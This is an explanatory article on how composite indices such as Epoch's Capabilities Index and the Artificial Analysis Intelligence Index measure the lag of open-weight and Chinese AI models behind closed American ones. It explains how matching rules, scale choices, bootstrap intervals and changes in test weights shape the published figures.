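# How far open-weight and Chinese AI models trail the frontier, as measured by composite indices

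## What it means for one group of models to be months behind another

Some developers let anyone download their large language models, while others keep theirs closed, running them on their own servers and selling access. Several organisations estimate how far downloadable models trail closed ones and how far Chinese models trail American ones, and in spring 2026 three of them published very different figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, found that the best American model in March 2026 led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on ratings built from people's votes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that between January and late May the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, under a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards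 and Innovation, put the downloadable Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed much like a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

These three figures measure different things, so they can differ without any of the publishers having made a mistake. Stanford's figure is a difference in score, while Epoch's and CAISI's are lengths of time. Stanford and CAISI compared countries, and Epoch compared ways of releasing a model. The publishers also used different tests and different rules for deciding that one model has caught another. These choices need names before anyone can say how much real disagreement remains.

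### Open against closed, and China against the United States

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Epoch's tables sort open weights by licence into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial use, and all three count as open-weight. A closed model can be used only through its developer's service or that of a licensed host.

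A group's frontier on a given date is the best score that any of its released models has reached by then. Open, closed, American and Chinese models each have their own frontier, which never falls because a record stands until a better model comes out. A frontier based on release dates doesn't count the time a company uses a model internally before launch. Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that the company's employees had used a model of that name, possibly in a different version, since 24 February, six weeks earlier.

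People who compare open with closed models usually want to know how soon the strongest capabilities become available to everybody, which is how Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, frames the comparison. People who compare China with the United States are more often thinking about strategic advantage. In practice the two comparisons produce similar pictures because, as Epoch AI explains in its analysis of the two countries, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American models at the frontier are closed. Comparing the best open model with the best closed one therefore usually means comparing a Chinese model with an American one.

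The open-weight and Chinese groups mostly overlap, but not entirely. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are American open-weight models, and the French company Mistral also publishes open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Dola-Seed are Chinese but closed. These exceptions can change which models are compared. On the ratings that Stanford HAI used for March 2026, the top Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464 points, and the top open-weight model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 1,454. Both trailed the American leader, Claude Opus 4.6, so the Chinese gap was ten points smaller than the open-weight gap.

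Llama made a larger difference in 2024. Its biggest version, Llama 3.1 405B, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI reported in its October 2025 edition that the gap between open and closed models had vanished until OpenAI released o1-mini. Llama counts as American in a comparison of countries, and Epoch AI never found China less than four months behind the United States between 2023 and the end of 2025. The two analyses used slightly different matching rules, which may explain part of the contrast, but an American model could hardly have narrowed China's gap.

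### From scores to months

A model can catch up in programming and remain well behind in mathematics. To say that one group trails another overall, publishers need a composite index, which combines each model's results on several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of tests it has chosen for its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) statistically to results on many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI. The ratings that Stanford reports come from votes on pairs of answers instead of tests, but they also give one number per model, and what follows applies to them too.

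On a plot of such scores against time, each group's frontier is a staircase that rises with each new record. The point gap is the vertical distance between the two staircases on a given date. The lag is the horizontal distance, or how long after the leading group the trailing group reached its current score. A forward-looking lag instead starts from the leading group's score on a given date and measures how long the trailing group takes to reach it.

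A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the closed frontier is at 9 for the six months before month 0, then rises to 10 at month 0 and to 20 at month 6. An open model scoring 9.5 comes out at month 8, and no open model beats it until one scores 20 at month 16.

At month 8 the point gap is 20 minus 9.5, or 10.5. The lag depends on the matching rule, the condition under which a trailing model counts as having caught an earlier leading one. If the open model must equal the earlier score, 9.5 falls short of 10. The closed frontier has been above 9.5 since month 0, so the lag is 8 months. If the rule allows a shortfall of one point, 9.5 matches 10. The closed frontier stayed at 10 until month 6, so the lag is 2 months.

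Estimates of the lag depend on how close a trailing model's score must be to count as having caught up. In its October 2025 edition, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2, with an ECI score of 125, as having caught GPT-4, with 126, because the difference was too small to distinguish from statistical noise. Its analysis of the US and China treats models within one ECI point of each other as equal. Epoch AI also calculated that the four-month lag estimated in spring 2026 would have been six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Some leniency is reasonable because every score carries some error, and a strict rule can turn a half-point measurement error into several months of lag. But this leniency favors only the trailing model, so it can shorten the estimated lag but never lengthen it.

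Publishers also measure the lag from different dates. In the example, the two-month figure counts from the day the closed frontier moved clearly past the open model's score. CAISI instead counted from the release of the matched model when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, also counts from the release of the earliest proprietary model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. By that count, if the half-point shortfall is ignored, the open model of month 8 matches a model released at month 0, and the lag is again 8 months.

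A trailing model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier leader, so scaling01 bounds the lag using the release dates of the leading models with the closest scores above and below it. In this example, the open model scored 9.5, and the closed models that scored 10 and 9 came out 8 and 14 months before it. Since 9.5 is halfway between 9 and 10, interpolation gives a lag of 11 months.

The forward-looking lag in the example is 10 months, because closed models reached 20 at month 6 and open models reached it at month 16. At month 8, 8 of those months still remain. Nobody could have known the lag at that point, which is why most published figures are backward-looking. A forward-looking figure given in advance is a forecast, and scaling01 points out that it rests on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new models help research. The backward-looking figure does not reflect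 the size of the leader's latest step. If the closed frontier had jumped to 200 instead of 20 at month 6, the open model would still have been 8 months behind under the strict rule, though open models would presumably have taken much longer to match the new leader.

The result also depends on the analysis window, the span of dates over which a publisher averages a gap or lag. A lag grows by one day every day until the trailing group releases something better. In the example, the lenient lag grows from 2 months when the open model comes out to 10 months just before its successor does, and averages 6 months over that period. Epoch AI averages day by day in this way from 1 January to 28 May 2026. A lag calculated on the day of a strong open release will be shorter than the average.

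### Why the scale drops out of a strict lag

A strict lag, unlike a point gap, does not depend on the units of the index. Let L(s) be the leading group's frontier on day s, and T(t) the trailing group's frontier on day t. The strict lag on day t is the time since the last day s on which L(s) was no higher than T(t). This definition uses only the order of the models' scores and their release dates, not the size of the differences between scores. If we apply a function that preserves the order of the scores, such as tripling or, for positive numbers, squaring, L(s) exceeds T(t) exactly when it did before, so the last day s and the lag stay the same.

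The table applies this to the invented example at month 8.

| Treatment of the scores | Older closed model | Open model | Closed frontier | Point gap | Strict lag | Lag with one point forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 10.5 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Tripled | 30 | 28.5 | 60 | 31.5 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Squared | 100 | 90.25 | 400 | 309.75 | 8 months | 8 months |
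| Divided by twenty | 0.5 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.525 | 8 months | none |

The point gap ranges from about half a point to more than 300 points, while the strict lag stays at 8 months. Percentage gaps are no more reliable as a measure of time. Adding 100 to every score in the first row leaves the point gap at 10.5 but cuts the closed frontier's lead over the open model from 111 percent to less than 10 percent. A small percentage gap alone is therefore poor evidence that two groups are close in time.

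The last column shows the problem with tolerances fixed in points. One point is a much larger allowance on a compressed scale than on a stretched one, so a lag that depends on it also depends on the scale's units. Epoch's statistical rule for 2026 avoids this problem. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores each time, and accepts a match if the open model scores higher than the earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model scores higher, so it doesn't affect the result. The amount of data does affect it, because the recalculated scores of a trailing model with few results vary widely, and the model can pass the 5 percent mark more easily than a well-tested model with the same estimated score.

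The argument about strict lags implies that two indices covering the same models, with the same release dates and the same strict rule, can give different lags only if they rank at least one trailing model and one leading model in opposite order. A difference in units can't explain the disagreement, so explaining it requires finding the pair of models whose order differs, and then the tests responsible. For example, in July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third among all models on the Artificial Analysis index, but scaling01's preliminary calculation of its ECI score put it between two OpenAI models from February and March, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

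The measured lag also depends on which models an index covers. Epoch gives an ECI score only to models with enough published results. In October 2025, it had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, two open-weight models that it expected to score higher than the leading open model in the index. An index that included them could have shown a shorter lag while ranking all the other models in the same order.

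The argument also does not extend to lags read off fitted curves. Some analysts draw a smooth trend through each group's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the trends. scaling01 prefers this method because it evens out irregular release dates and shows whether the gap is widening. A fitted curve depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Tripling every score leaves the lag between two straight-line trends unchanged, but squaring the scores bends the trends and changes the lag. The lag therefore also depends on which curve the analyst fits. For the Artificial Analysis index, whose scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, scaling01 used an S-shaped curve.

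## Lags from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) three times to estimate how far open-weight or Chinese models trail the frontier, and found average lags of three and a half, four and seven months. The estimates differ even though they all use the same index, partly because of how Epoch builds the score and partly because of how it converts scores into months.

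### How the index joins different benchmarks

Few models have results on every benchmark. Testers have little reason to fill the gaps, because new models score close to 100 percent on old tests and old models score close to zero on new ones. A plain average of the available results would favour models that happened to take easy tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models are among those ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, financed the paper and employs two of its five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index, which now covers 41 benchmarks, is an independent Epoch product.

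The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch's version predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch rescales and publishes as the ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The logistic function σ converts the difference between them into an expected score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent. The expected score approaches 100 percent as C rises above D and zero as C falls below D.

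The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score changes around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it hardly separates models further away because they all score near 0 or 100 percent.

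On a given benchmark, each additional ECI point adds the same amount, α, to the logarithm of the odds (the expected score divided by what is missing from 100 percent). The scale is linear in this sense, so a ten-point gap means as much at 100 as at 140. The effect on scores still differs between benchmarks. On the two curves above, an increase from 148 to 156 raises a model's expected score from about 55 to 70 percent on WeirdML and from about 63 to 90 percent on ARC-AGI.

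Models that took several tests make it possible to compare scores from different benchmarks. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scored 80 percent on X and 20 percent on Y. By the formula, A is about 14 points above the difficulty of X and 14 points below that of Y, so Y is about 28 points harder. If model B scored 50 percent on X and model C scored 50 percent on Y, then C is about 28 points more capable than B, although they never took the same test.

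In this invented case, model A is the only link between B and C, so one unlucky result for A would move C relative to B. The real index has many such links, and Ho and colleagues left out every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. But an open-weight model and the closed model it has supposedly caught may still have been tested on partly different benchmarks, and then the comparison between them relies on these links.

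Real scores never follow the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They gave the program no release dates or figures for computing power, so the steady rise of the frontier that they found is a result of the fit rather than an assumption. The method also does not favour closed models over open ones.

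The choice of benchmarks can still favour one group of models. Classical item response theory works with the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks publish nothing more detailed. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight in the index. If a group of models does especially well on one kind of test, its scores will rise as Epoch adds more benchmarks of that kind. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

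They also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Overall, the single number predicted scores fairly well. On average, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. That is good enough to rank models several points apart. The ranking is less reliable for models that have different strengths and are only one or two points apart, and the lag often depends on comparing such models.

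Some of the raw results come from developers, who may report only the tests on which their models did well, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and by adding results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not the model did well. It leaves out vote-based ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

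### The anchors and the meaning of a point

The formula does not fix a scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged, because the differences between them stay the same, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch therefore sets two scores by convention, giving 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. All other scores follow from these.

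Ho and colleagues' paper uses a different scale, which can be converted to ECI points as a check. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit equals about 24 points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51 units, converts to about 147 ECI points, close to the 146.76 in the table behind Epoch's comparison of China and the United States. In the paper, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points. Epoch AI later found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

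Ho and colleagues compared capabilities with time horizons to relate ECI points to something outside the index. The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that five more ECI points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a model eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long. This is only a rough guide, because it describes models in general as of 2025. An open-weight model may do better or worse on long tasks than its index score suggests.

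Scores also change after publication. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can shift the score of another that nobody has retested. Scores from different editions of the index are therefore not directly comparable, and even the order of two models can change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the edition that Epoch used to compare China and the United States, but a quarter of a point behind it in the May 2026 edition.

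Such changes can alter a lag after it has been measured. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.60 in the edition used to compare countries, more than two points behind o3's 146.76. In the May edition it scored 146.46, 0.81 behind o3's 147.27. Under the one-point rule that Epoch AI applied to the two countries, DeepSeek-V3.2 had caught o3 on the later scores but not on the earlier ones.

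### Bootstrap samples and paired comparisons

Whether one model has caught up with another depends on the difference between their scores, which can be more certain than either score. Epoch AI used a bootstrap for its May 2026 estimate. It drew results at random from its collection, with replacement, so that a resampled collection contained some results several times and others not at all, and then refitted the scores. The spread of the refitted scores measures how much they depend on which results happen to be available.

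The intervals from this procedure are wide. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released before Kimi K3, scores 151.60, with an interval of 148.44 to 159.28. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.45, with an interval of 150.79 to 161.36. Even GPT-5, which defines the value 150, has an interval of 146.38 to 157.62. For nearly all the leading models, the intervals extend much further up than down, which suggests that much of the uncertainty shifts their scores together, without changing which model is ahead.

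Epoch therefore compared models within the same resample. Suppose an open model scores 150 in one resample and 157 in another, while a closed model scores 152 and 159. The closed model leads by two points in both resamples, but comparing the open model's 157 with the closed model's 152 would suggest that the open model might be ahead. Pairing the scores removes the movement they share and leaves only the uncertainty that could reverse the order.

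In these paired comparisons, Epoch counted a closed model as caught unless it was significantly better than the open model at the 5 percent level. This requirement is weak, because an open model that loses nine comparisons out of ten still meets it, although most readers would not call the two models equal. The test shows whether the data can rule out that the open model has caught up.

Epoch AI has since changed how the index handles uncertainty. It now fits a Bayesian model, which yields a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope, and publishes the mean of each capability with a 90 percent interval. Each benchmark has its own noise level in the model, so erratic benchmarks carry less weight. The model also assumes less scatter near the ends of the scale. If a benchmark's results typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50 percent, they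 should scatter by only about 4 points around an expected 95 percent.

The entry requirement is also stricter, as a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. Scores outside that range reveal little about its capability. Epoch now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the other models' intervals describe their distance from these two. This removes part of the shared movement that made the earlier intervals so wide.

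### Three averages from one index

In 2024, before the index existed, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones. The three lags it has since estimated from the index are all shorter, and each estimate uses a different combination of groups, dates and rules.

| | Published October 2025 | Scores to December 2025 | Published May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing and leading group | Open-weight and closed | Chinese and American | Open-weight and closed |
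| Analysis window | January 2023 to October 2025 | 2023 to December 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average taken over | Score levels | Days | Days |
| Trailing model counts as having caught up if | the difference is not statistically significant | it is no more than 1 point behind | it is ahead in at least 5% of paired resamples |
| Average lag | 3.5 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Published range | 1.1 to 5.3 months (90% interval) | 4 to 14 months (shortest and longest) | None |
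| Average point gap | 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14) | None | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI drew a horizontal line between the open and closed frontiers at every score where it could. Each line shows how much later open models reached that score than closed models did. The lines averaged 3.5 months, although Epoch's headline gives the lag as three months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while in the summer of 2024 the open and closed frontiers were level.

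To compare China with the United States, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model to date on each day and counted the time since the leading American model was last at or below that model's level. It left out the first model at each country's frontier, because the data start in January 2023 and these models were probably not the best of their time. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch's page shows no Chinese model above o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

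The ranges of these two estimates are not comparable. The 4 to 14 months for China are the shortest and longest lags on any day, while the 1.1 to 5.3 months for open-weight models are a confidence interval for the average lag. Individual open-weight lags went well outside that interval, such as the 14 months for DeepSeek-V2. The figures therefore don't establish that the Chinese lag was far more erratic than the open-weight lag.

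The May 2026 estimate again compares open-weight models with closed ones, and it covers only about five months. The average gap is eight points, which Epoch AI notes is similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's collection of research on open models contained no newer estimate of the general gap. Its later figures cover particular skills. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate cybersecurity index, which Epoch AI says includes many benchmarks that are not part of the general ECI.

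### Why the averages differ

Only the effect of the matching rule in 2026 is known in months, because Epoch calculated that estimate under both rules. The groups, dates, data and averaging method were the same, so the rule accounts for the whole difference between four months and six. The causes of the difference between 3.5 and 7 months can be identified, but Epoch did not publish similar variants of those two earlier estimates, so the published results do not show how many months each cause contributed.

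Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, which brought the lag of open-weight models to zero until o1-mini came out on 12 September. In the October 2025 edition of the index, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.05, against 130.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Other rules would also have given a short lag. If models within one point of each other counted as equal, Llama 3.1 405B would have matched GPT-4o (128.42), and the lag on Llama's release day would have been 33 days, counted from the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. Without any allowance, the lag would have been 71 days, counted from the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May. Llama shortened the open-weight lag considerably but did not affect the Chinese lag. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored only 125.47 in the same edition, more than a point behind Claude 3 Opus, which dated from February.

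Averaging over score levels instead of days also changes the result. In the invented example from the previous section, the closed frontier rose from 9 to 10 at month 0 and to 20 at month 6, while open models reached 9.5 at month 8 and 20 at month 16. Under a strict rule, the lag is 8 months for scores between 9 and 9.5, 16 months for scores between 9.5 and 10, and 10 months for scores between 10 and 20. The last range is by far the widest, so the average over levels is about 10.2 months. The average over the days from month 8 to month 16 is 12 months, because the daily lag grows from 8 to 16 months.

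The difference grows if someone does the calculation before the open models have caught up. At month 15, open models have still not passed 9.5, so the average over levels covers only scores from 9 to 9.5 and is 8 months. It leaves out the scores from 9.5 to 20, although closed models reached them 9 to 15 months earlier. The daily average up to month 15 is 11.5 months because it includes the wait so far.

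Epoch's October 2025 estimate omitted unmatched scores in the same way. The best open-weight model with an ECI score at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 139.63 points, while GPT-5 had 150. No open model had matched the scores near the top, so Epoch couldn't measure a lag for them and left them out of the average. Whether, and by how much, this shortened the estimate depends on how long open models eventually took to reach those scores. Either way, the 3.5-month average is weak evidence of how far open models trailed the newest closed models that autumn.

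GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it for more than a year. A daily average of the Chinese lag includes all those days, so a lag that is still growing gets more weight the longer it lasts. An average over levels gives each point on the scale the same weight, however many days open models took to reach it.

The two earlier estimates also use different matching rules. The October 2025 estimate used a significance test, under which Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite scoring almost two points lower. Under the other estimate's one-point rule, it would not have matched.

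Epoch AI's estimates are too weak to show that open-weight models fell further behind between October 2025 and May 2026, though Epoch described the gap as slightly larger in May. The May estimate of four months lies well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed both the averaging method and the time window between the two estimates. The earlier window included the summer of 2024, when there was briefly no gap, while the later window included no such period. A test for a trend would have to apply the same method of calculating the gap to a single edition of the index.

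The point gap provides a rough check on the lag without a matching rule. In the May 2026 edition, the closed frontier rose from 150.00 (GPT-5, 7 August 2025) to 159.35 (GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026), or about 13 points a year. At that pace, an eight-point gap equals a little over seven months, which is longer than Epoch's average lag even under the stricter rule. This conversion assumes steady progress, and a different pair of models would give a slightly different pace. Still, it suggests that a four-month lag is near the short end of what the index supports for early 2026.

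### Kimi K2.6 under different matching rules

Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates these rules with real scores. It scored 151.60 in Epoch's May 2026 edition, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.45. Under a strict rule, the lag since Gemini 3 Pro's release is 153 days, or five months.

The table shows what happens if the rule forgives a shortfall of a few points.

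| Shortfall forgiven | First closed leader still out of reach | Released | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 1 point | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 2 points | GPT-5.2 (153.72) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| 3 points | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28) and GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89) | 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

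An allowance of one point doesn't change the lag, because Kimi K2.6 is 1.85 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. An allowance of three points cuts the lag by more than half. Kimi K2.6 then counts as equal to every closed model up to GPT-5.2 Pro, so the lag is measured from 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models. The lag falls in jumps as the allowance grows because there are gaps between record-setting models, such as the eight weeks between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

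Epoch's own rule may have treated Kimi K2.6 as any of these rows does, or even more generously. The published intervals aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show how often Kimi K2.6 beat a given model within the same resample. Nor is it enough to check whether the intervals overlap. A rule based on overlap would declare Kimi K2.6 equal to GPT-5.5 Pro, since the interval of Kimi K2.6 extends to 159.28 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro begins at 155.79, even though GPT-5.5 Pro scores almost eight points higher.

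The lag also depends on the starting date. If Kimi K2.6 counts as equal to GPT-5.2 Pro and the lag runs from GPT-5.2 Pro's release, the lag is 130 days instead of 74. CAISI also counted from the matched model's release for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A smooth trend gives a longer lag than any row of the table. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 in late September 2025, which puts the model almost seven months behind. The strict lag is shorter because it holds the closed frontier at its old level until Gemini 3 Pro's release.

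On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the closed frontier, which was then GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 157.73. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 7.8 points. The lag in time grew by only three days under every rule in the table, because Kimi K2.6 still matched the same earlier models.

The same edition also shows how a strict rule can turn a tiny score difference into a lag of months. On 7 April, less than two weeks before Kimi K2.6, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. GPT-5 had come out exactly eight months earlier, so under a strict rule GLM-5.1 had not caught up and was at least eight months behind. GLM-5.1's interval runs from 147.55 to 157.07, which is too wide to tell which of the two models is better. An allowance of a tenth of a point would have counted GLM-5.1 as matching GPT-5, whereas Kimi K2.6 would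 need an allowance of 2.6 points to match GPT-5.2 Pro.

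## Gaps on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index than Epoch uses for the ECI. The index is a weighted average of results from about ten tests, which the company chooses and runs itself. During 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by between 3 and 16 points. New models account for much of that variation, but the company also changed the tests and weights several times, and one revision doubled the gap between two unchanged models.

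### The tests and their weights

Because the index is a weighted average, the gap between two models is a weighted average too. If test i has weight wᵢ, and a closed and an open model score cᵢ and oᵢ on it, then:

index gap = Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ − oᵢ)

A test on which the two models score the same narrows the gap between their index scores. Dropping that test widens the gap, and so does giving more weight to a test on which the open model is far behind.

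The table gives the weights in four versions, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and, for version 4.1, the company's announcement. Version 4.0 weighted its four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general.

| Test | Task | v4.0 (January 2026) | v4.1 (June) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office documents and spreadsheets | included | 20% | 10% | – |
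| 𝜏²-Bench, later 𝜏³-Bench | Customer service with tools | included | 14% | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting weeks | – | – | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computing tasks on a command line | included | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | included | 8% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | – | – | 15% |
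| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | – | – | – | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert questions in many subjects | included | 12% | 10% | 10% (a subset) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | included | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | included | 6% | 10% | 10% (harder version) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall without invention | included | 12% | 15% | 15% |
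| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | included | 6% | 5% | – |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | – | – | 10% | 5% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | included | – | – | – |

The first four rows cover agentic office work, in which a model uses tools over many steps to finish a job. They made up 34 percent of version 4.1, 30 percent of version 4.3 and 20 percent of version 5.0. Terminal-Bench is also agentic, but the company counts it as coding.

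Part or all of the grading on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase consists of comparing two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis turns the outcomes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a larger lead means a higher expected share of wins. To convert a model's AA-Briefcase rating into a test score, the current version of the index subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points to the test score and, at the test's 15 percent weight, 0.75 points to the index.

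### Point gaps during 2026

When version 4.0 of the index came out in January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 points and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 was the highest-scoring open-weight model with 42, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* (2026). DeepLearning.AI discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. The table shows the gap from that release onward.

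| Date in 2026 | Version | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GLM-4.7, 42 | GPT-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 20 April | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all 57 | 3 |
| 30 April | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 16 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
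| 7 September | 4.3 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 9 |
| Late September | 4.3 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | about 12 |

The gap was smallest on 20 April, when Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) put the new model three points behind the leaders. GPT-5.5 widened it to six points by the end of the month. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared the six-point gap of 30 April with one of about 13 points a year earlier, when DeepSeek V3 0324 scored 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35. The later rows show no continued decline, although some analysts have extrapolated the narrowing to a date when the gap reaches zero.

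The gap in June was 16 points if Claude Fable 5 counts as released. Anthropic had launched it a week before the comparison, but it was unavailable that day. The gap was 12 points against Claude Opus 4.8, the best model available at the time, which scored 56. GLM-5.2 then raised the top open-weight score by seven points.

The late September figures come from two sources. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached the top on 22 September. Xiaomi, the Chinese company behind the MiMo models, gave the open-weight score of 46.3 for its own model, as SiliconANGLE reported that month.

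All the open-weight leaders in the table are Chinese, but they were not always the best Chinese models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which copies the scores as of 7 June, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max at 56.6 and MiniMax M3 at 54.7. Artificial Analysis named MiniMax M3, not Qwen3.7 Max, among the leading open-weight models that month. China was therefore at most 4.8 points behind, and open-weight models 6.7.

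The gap also varied between tests. On 30 April, the three leading open-weight models scored 43 to 46 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, against 61 percent for GPT-5.5. They scored 4 to 12 percent on CritPt, against 27 percent, and 34 to 36 percent on HLE, against 44 percent. Each of these gaps is wider than six points, so Kimi K2.6 must have averaged less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the remaining tests.

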